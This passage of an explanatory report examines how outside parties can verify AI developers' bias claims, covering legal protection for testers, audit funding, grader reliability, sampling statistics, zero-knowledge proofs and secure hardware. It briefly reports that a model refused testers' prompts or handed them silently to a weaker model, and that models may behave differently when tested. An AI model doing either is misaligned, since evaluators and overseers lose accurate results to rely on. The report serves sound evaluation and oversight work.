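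National wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Canada, like Kenya, translated and annotated material for the joint exercises, but there is no record that either country ran a model. It is unclear from the documents whether either wanted a larger role.

The framework defines independence partly as the ability to run and repeat a test, so evaluators who control their infrastructure are bound to look more independent, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They also count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but company credits as only partly its own. That is reasonable for a single study, but a foundation, like a company, can decline to renew its support.

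The distinction between design and infrastructure also applies to bias tests, though most of the twelve projects tested ability or safety instead. Suppose a Kenyan team writes paired prompts in Kiswahili to check whether a chatbot treats the country's ethnic groups equally, and a foreign institute scores the answers with its own AI grader. In the 2025 exercise, automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The team might be the first to notice the grader's mistakes, but it could not replace the grader.

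### Testing without permission

A newspaper can open a few accounts and test a chatbot without a contract with the developer, but the developer can suspend the accounts or threaten to sue if the test breaks its terms of use. Researchers have therefore asked for "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith testers from legal action and from losing access.

Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told an October 2024 workshop, described by Stanford HAI, that existing protections for security researchers do not explicitly cover tests for bias. Someone who tests whether a chatbot can be used to steal passwords may therefore have protection that someone who tests it for discrimination lacks. Deb Raji, who co-wrote the follow-up to Gender Shades, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

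It is hard to tell how many tests this has prevented, because researchers seldom publish anything about projects they drop. Geiger said real examples would help the campaign for legal change, which suggests campaigners did not have enough.

Companies can voluntarily offer testers legal protection. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that invite outsiders to look for flaws, said these programmes had reduced participants' legal risks. But the company that invites the testers usually sets the scope, and it could leave out political bias or withdraw the invitation. A law protecting testers would be more dependable, especially for journalists whom the company would never invite.

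Developers need to block people who steal data or copy a model and call it research. A law could still allow this by protecting only tests that collect no private data, don't overload the service and use the answers solely to evaluate the model. Most bias tests would qualify easily, since asking for two reference letters is much less dangerous than asking for help with a weapon.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, presented a related proposal at the workshop for a standard procedure for reporting flaws to developers, with a process for settling disputes. That could have helped when Anthropic and the non-profit that tested election answers disagreed, each citing a different interface. The drawback for bias tests is that developers who get early notice also learn which answers to correct.

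### Separating the money from the result

Pooled funding is one way to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. Several companies or foundations pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should have no seats on evaluators' boards. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) prefers public funding for institutes that are legally protected from the interests of the companies they test.

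If companies pay into a shared pool, the evaluator need not fear losing a client over one bad result. But the companies still share an interest in gentle tests, and if they dislike the results, they can all reduce their contributions. Public money avoids that problem but gives the government of the day some influence, and governments have their own political interests in what counts as bias. A mixture of funders is probably safest, provided the evaluator could survive losing any one of them.

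Pooled money is not enough if the company still chooses who gets it. If a neutral body assigned auditors, a vendor could not look for the most lenient one, and the auditor would not have to please the vendor to get next year's work. In New York, this might have removed any pressure on the auditor that never published a failure. But it would not have made the 373 employers that published no audit commission one, or supplied the missing data on applicants' race.

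Assignment also requires a list of competent auditors, which means some form of accreditation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warned in 2022 that claims that a product has been audited are hard to verify without shared standards. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI similarly said at the 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, or on which subjects. The subject matters because an expert in hiring statistics may know little about political bias.

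Accreditation could do harm if only accredited firms were allowed to test or publish. A rule requiring every evaluator to carry expensive insurance, for example, would exclude most university groups and newspapers. It makes more sense to require accreditation only for audits with legal consequences and leave everyone else free to test and publish.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh combine these remedies in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo (28 September 2026). They call for a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditing firms, oversee them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would fund the system through fees.

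Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products. They also cite the financial audits of public companies, but that example supports only part of their plan. An independent board oversees the accounting firms, yet each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

The plan's main weakness is that the fee is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, much as a New York employer can decide that its tool isn't covered. Congress could address this by making large public contracts conditional on joining. Buyers could also ask developers why they hadn't joined.

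Political influence is harder to deal with. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise, and that partisan pressure on them has increased. This is a good reason to have private firms do the testing. But the clearinghouse would give the government direct oversight of those firms, and an administration that disliked an auditor's definition of bias could pressure the clearinghouse to revoke that auditor's accreditation. The danger is greater for political bias than for crash tests, because both parties agree that cars should protect their passengers.

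For hiring tools, where the law already specifies much of the calculation, assigned auditors would clearly improve on New York's system. They would work best with two measures that Gerchick and colleagues recommend, a public register of audits and a ban on overwriting old ones. For political bias, letting one body choose all the evaluators would be risky, and having several independent evaluators with different funders is a better safeguard.

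### Firms that sell evaluation

Some of the strongest arguments for outside evaluation come from firms that stand to profit from it. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* compares AI developers to the meatpackers of the 1900s and calls for independent certification. The company names political bias as a major area of its work and considers expert private bodies best placed to set and enforce the standards. Like Hickok, it objects to letting vendors evaluate themselves under M-26-04. If agencies had to ask for an outside certificate instead, firms like Forum AI would probably gain customers.

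New York's law has already created such a market. Timko and Schmidt wrote their account of the Comptroller's review for the blog of DCI, the firm that conducted the HireVue audits, and it ends by inviting readers to contact DCI about their own audits. In its account, the law firm DLA Piper advises employers to consider hiring lawyers to review their audits. The two accounts agree on the Comptroller's main findings, but both firms benefit when employers worry about enforcement.

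An argument can be right even if the party making it has a commercial interest, and developers who defend self-testing have one too. Forum AI is right that a user can't easily detect a slight political slant from a few conversations. But it asks for assessors with "no financial stake in the outcome" without explaining who would pay them. If the developer pays, the certifier has a stake in getting hired again. Before relying on a certificate, a government buyer should ask how many paying clients the certifier has failed, and whether it was free to publish those results.

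## What it takes to verify a published bias claim

A buyer who trusts the evaluator still has to work out what a published figure means. Suppose a school district wants to use Claude in civics lessons because Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it scored 99 per cent for even-handedness. The district can't tell from the percentage alone what Anthropic counted as even-handed, or whether pupils will get the model that Anthropic tested.

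### Questions to ask about the 99 per cent

- **Which model did the developer test, and with what settings?** In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the political test with and without a system prompt. Without one, the underlying model scored 98.3 per cent and its predecessor 94.9 per cent. With the Claude app's system prompt, the new model did about as well as other recent ones. A district that built its own app on the older model, without a similar system prompt, would probably have got less even-handed answers than users of the Claude app. Settings can also differ within one document. Anthropic ran the political test on Claude Sonnet 5 with a system prompt and the stereotype benchmark without one.
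- **How did the developer choose the prompts?** The rise from 94.9 to 98.3 per cent came from two kinds of request: funny stories that argue a political position, and attempts to persuade the user. A test without them would have shown little or no improvement.
- **Who graded the answers, and by what rule?** Anthropic says it looked for a middle course. If both answers had to use words like "although" in the same place, models would rarely pass. If they only had to be the same length, the test would miss loaded wording. A score of 99 per cent therefore depends on how high the developer set the bar.
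- **How many answers did the grader score, and what is the margin of error?** Anthropic's documented runs use 1,350 pairs. If the October run did too, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01/1,350), or about half a percentage point. But the pairs cover only 150 topics, and if a model's nine pairs on a topic tended to fail together, the margin could be as wide as 1.6 points. Rounding hides differences too, since "99 per cent" could mean anything from 7 to 20 failed pairs.
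- **Is the model in use the one that the developer tested?** re-cinq, which published a small audit of hiring bias in 2026, requested some models by names such as "mistral-large-latest", which point to whatever version is current. It looked up the exact versions about nine days after collecting the answers, and warns that a rerun could reach different ones.

The model a tester pays for may not be the one that answers. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, outside organisations that tested Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't notice would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, so a checker should compare the test results with the model's answers to real users and to prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

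Changes to the testing software can also change a model's score. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic changed how its software handled answers in unusual formats, and the scores of older models moved slightly. The company reran most of the older models and rightly left Fable 5, which it had not rerun, out of the comparison. Readers can't safely compare scores from two system cards without checking that the software stayed the same.

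### What 36 pairs can prove

On the day Anthropic published the 99 per cent figure, The Stochastic Parrot tested Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and two models from other companies on 36 mirror-image pairs of its own. It did not test Opus 5.5, which had also scored 99 per cent. The site is machine-run, so its results are more useful as an illustration of the statistics than as evidence about Claude.

Two graders from outside Anthropic scored the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed each of them on 35. A perfect score looks like strong support for the 99 per cent, but a model with a much lower true rate could also get one. If the model passes a share p of all possible pairs, its chance of passing 36 random ones is p³⁶. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the lowest rate that the result supports with 95 per cent confidence:

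p = 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.92

The perfect score is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 92 per cent. A model that passes 95 per cent of pairs, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's April results, would get 36 out of 36 about one time in six (0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16). So the test could not show whether Claude had improved since April. Each pair is also worth almost 3 points, which is why the choice of grader mattered.

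A larger sample would narrow the range. A checker who found no failures in 299 pairs could conclude that the true rate is at least 99 per cent. But a model whose true rate is exactly 99 per cent would pass all 299 pairs only one time in 20. It makes more sense to use a thousand pairs or more, expect some failures and estimate the rate.

The site couldn't confirm Anthropic's figure with its own pairs, though, however many it ran, because the two tests use different questions and grade them differently. To check the figure, someone would have to rerun Anthropic's prompts with the same settings, grader and rules. New pairs test whether Claude is also even-handed on topics that Anthropic didn't choose, which probably matters more to the school district.

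Small tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. The Stochastic Parrot sent OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a Republican and a Democratic version of the same email request, ten times each. The model refused the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If the refusal rates were really equal, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the site chose which pairs to repeat, but anyone can check the result by sending the same two requests another hundred times.

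### A replication that changed one condition at a time

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, is a much better model for a replication. Its author repeated the Washington Post's test of political questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first with the newspaper's own instructions and then with fewer and fewer of them:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
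|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Repeated with the same instructions | About the same | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The repeat with the Post's own instructions rules out the possibility that the newspaper miscounted or tested the models on an unlucky day. OpenAI had said that it couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, but an outsider could. The later rows show how much the result depends on the set-up. Even the sentence "Do not give the essay a title", which has no political content, may have made the answers more one-sided, perhaps because an essay usually argues for one position. The difference was within the margin of error, but the possibility of an effect is a good reason for evaluators to publish their instructions word for word.

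The last row is the most open to dispute. The author kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed, for example, the question about conquering territory for resources. The rule is sensible, but the author was arguing against the Post's conclusion, and a different cut-off would have given a different percentage. Critics can test other cut-offs because the code and raw data are public.

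The replication also applied a stricter rule, which counted an answer as left-leaning if it favoured the left's arguments at all, even if it included both sides. Under that rule, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions leaned left, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude's. The replication's results therefore contradict the claim that ChatGPT nearly always leaves out the right's arguments, but they support the claim that it leans left.

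### How far to trust an AI grader

The LessWrong article used AI models to grade more than 1,000 answers and checked the grades in several ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of 180 labels that the Post had assigned. The author also graded 30 answers without seeing the model's verdicts, and all 30 grades matched. Few developers publish as much about their checks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi complains that most of that model's system card is Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision.

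In Anthropic's political test of November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92 per cent of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94 per cent of the time, on whether a pair of responses was even-handed. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people. It may well be right, but two models can consistently make the same mistake, and the company does not report how often Claude's grades matched a person's.

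Raw agreement also looks better than it is when nearly every pair passes. Suppose two graders each fail 5 per cent of pairs and choose them at random. They would still agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

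Anthropic's graders may have done better than this. The six models in the test passed 89.5 per cent of pairs on average. If the graders scored answers from all six, chance agreement would be about 81 per cent and kappa about 0.57, which is moderate. A reader needs the share of passed pairs as well as the 92 per cent agreement rate to tell whether the graders did better.

Grading errors matter more as models improve. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8 per cent of pairs, which is eight times the share that fails when a model scores 99 per cent. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's pairs are uneven and the grader catches one in five of them. The grader will fail 1 per cent of pairs, and the developer will report a score of 99 per cent when the true figure is 95. People can check for this by regrading a random sample of the pairs that the grader passed, because regrading only the failures would not reveal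 the ones it missed. If they find no uneven pairs among 300, probably less than 1 per cent of the passed pairs are uneven.

Graders also differ in what they count as a failure. Anthropic manually examined why GPT-5 and Claude scored Llama 4 differently. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even when one merely remarked that the issue was complex, or when the argument for one side was much better. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Both graders had the same written rules, so the rules evidently left room for interpretation.

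#### Graders from the same family

An AI grader may also favour its own company's models. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which models overrated their own text. It also cites research on 305 language models, which found that models with a shared training history behave more alike, so they may share blind spots.

Anthropic's results show little sign of favouritism, since Claude graded two rivals above itself. But the company's main statistical check, a correlation of 0.86 between the even-handedness scores that Claude and GPT-5 gave, could easily have missed slight favouritism. Adding 3 points to both Claude models' scores would barely change this correlation, because Llama 4 scored so far below the rest. A better check would have each grader score the same answers without knowing who wrote them, and then compare how much each one favours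 its own company's models.

An obvious remedy is to have a model from another company check the grader's work. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this in July 2026. They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that most people had chosen option B. A second model then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The results for three of the five second models from other companies were:

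| Misleading hint | Qwen alone | Checked by GPT-4o | Checked by GLM-5 | Checked by Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people chose B | 83.0% | 88.7% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Experts recommend B | 66.5% | 82.8% | 71.5% | 50.0% |
| An irrelevant remark about B | 95.5% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| The user thinks it is B | 65.5% | 64.0% | 89.0% | 71.5% |

Having another company's model check the answers often reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 20 combinations of five checkers and four hints, though some of the falls were too small to rule out chance. Kimi-K2.5 was one of the models least affected by the hints when it answered alone but the worst checker on two of them, so resisting a bias and correcting it in another model's answers are apparently different skills.

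The study's comparison with checkers from the same family is less conclusive because both the checker and the model being checked changed. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's check of Qwen beat a same-family check on three of the four hints, but in the same-family check, the large Qwen model checked a much smaller Qwen model. They also found that the Qwen and GPT models behaved about as similarly as models within one family, so the company's name is a poor guide to whether a checker is independent.

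These questions had right answers, and the errors came from misleading hints, not from stereotypes or political slant. The results still give a developer reason to test a grader against careful human grades, on the exact kind of answer it will score, before relying on it, even if the grader comes from another company.

### Ways of checking a claim

Checkers can use several methods, and each one leaves a different part of the claim unproven:

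| Method | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and code | Others get the same score | Whether the model learned the questions in training |
| Unpublished test set | The model does well on questions it has not seen | Whether the questions are fair, since outsiders can't read them |
| Audit report | A named auditor stands behind the result | Whether the auditor was competent and free to report |
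| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular secret model gets a stated result on a stated test | Whether the test is valid |
| Secure hardware | A stated program ran on a stated model | Whether the test is valid and the hardware secure |

#### Published prompts and unpublished tests

Published prompts are the easiest to check, and critics can see what the developer left out. A checker can test whether a model learned them in training by writing new prompt pairs on new topics using the same method. If the model scores 99 per cent on the published pairs and 93 per cent on equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the published pairs.

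NIST avoids the problem by keeping the questions secret. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which started in July 2026, uses a closed environment to test models that developers volunteer. Organisations can contribute their own data set and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party and plans a public leaderboard that gives a measure of uncertainty with each score.

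The programme could suit bias tests well. A hospital or an employer could contribute real records that it would never publish, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. But the programme launched with results from one model on three tests, which cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so nobody can yet use it to check a claim about political even-handedness.

When a tester sends secret questions to a company's API, the company receives a copy. Some of the organisations that tested Claude Fable 5 held back their private prompts because of Anthropic's new data retention policy. A host can keep the questions secret by running the model on its own computers, as NIST does with face recognition software, but the developer must then trust the host with the model.

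The public also has to trust the host's choice of questions. If a test on political topics were secret, people would suspect that officials had slanted it. After each round, the host could publish a random tenth of the questions and replace them with new ones. This would let critics judge the test while keeping developers from seeing the remaining questions in advance.

#### Audit reports

Some evidence, such as job applicants' records, can't be published. An auditor can examine it under a contract and publish a report, which is how financial audits work. Readers then rely on the auditor's judgement, so the report has to contain enough detail for them to recognize a weak audit.

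A standard form would help prevent omissions like those in New York's audits. If every report had to give the model version, the number of cases in each group, the amount of missing data, the margin of error and who paid, readers would notice an empty field. The form should also include how long the auditor had. Thezvi notes that outside testers of Claude Opus 4.6 got only days, which is enough to run a set of prompts but hardly enough to follow up a strange result.

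A standard reporting form mainly makes reports easier to compare and omissions easier to spot, but it cannot make an auditor honest. A school district with no statistician on staff may still find a short report from a competent auditor more useful than a repository of 2,700 prompts that nobody there has time to run.

### A zero-knowledge fairness proof

Cryptographers have developed a way to check some claims about a secret model without trusting an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a vendor claims that its hiring model has a fairness gap of at most 5 points between men and women, but refuses to show anyone the weights. The procedure goes like this:

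1. The vendor runs the weights through a mathematical function that produces a short code, called a commitment, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the vendor can't later find different weights that fit it.
2. A regulator chooses the test applications and the formula for the gap. It should do this after the vendor has published the code, so that the vendor can't adjust the model to the test.
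3. The vendor runs the model on every application. Its software records each step of the calculation as an equation.
4. The software turns the equations into a compact proof. The proof establishes that weights matching the published code satisfy every equation and produce a gap of 5 points or less.
5. The regulator checks the proof against the code, the applications and the formula. If the real gap were 15 points, the vendor would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passed.

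The vendor could still use a different model on real applicants. To rule this out, it would have to attach another proof to its real decisions, showing that a model with the same code made them.

The main obstacle is computing time, because a neural network performs an enormous number of multiplications, and proving them takes far longer than doing them. *FairZK* (2025) reduced the work by calculating a limit on the model's unfairness from its weights and from summary figures about the people it will assess, without running the model on test applications. The system took 343 seconds to prove the result for a model with 47 million parameters, while earlier fairness proofs had handled models with only hundreds to thousands of parameters. That is large enough for many credit-scoring and hiring classifiers, but a small language model with 8 billion parameters is about 170 times bigger.

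Researchers have also proved that a language model produced a particular output, though these proofs didn't measure fairness. *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving all 2,700 answers in Anthropic's political test would take about four weeks on one machine, and the models behind the leading chatbots are probably much larger. The developer would also have to prove the grader's calculations if an AI model graded the answers, and no proof could cover the judgement of human graders.

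Even if a proof were free and instant, it would verify only the arithmetic. If the model marked down graduates of women's colleges but no test application mentioned one, a correct proof would not reveal the discrimination. Likewise, a developer could prove that its chatbot scored 99 per cent under a rule that counts bland non-answers as even-handed. The proof also wouldn't show whether the applications were real, since made-up ones produce equations just as easily. People would still have to read the questions and the scoring rule and decide whether they measure bias.

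### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner normally can't read. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program and model it ran. A checker compares this statement with the published test code and the model's commitment. The model runs almost normally, so this method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and works with far larger models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 this way.

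The method also lets the developer keep its weights private and the auditor keep its questions private. The two are combined only inside the sealed area, and only the scores leave it. The organisations that withheld their prompts from Claude Fable 5 could have tested it this way without giving Anthropic a copy of the prompts.

In exchange, the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who maintain the machine. Researchers have broken this kind of protection on computers they had physical access to, and a developer that tests a model in its own data centre has that access too. An audit with legal consequences should therefore run in a data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor controls.
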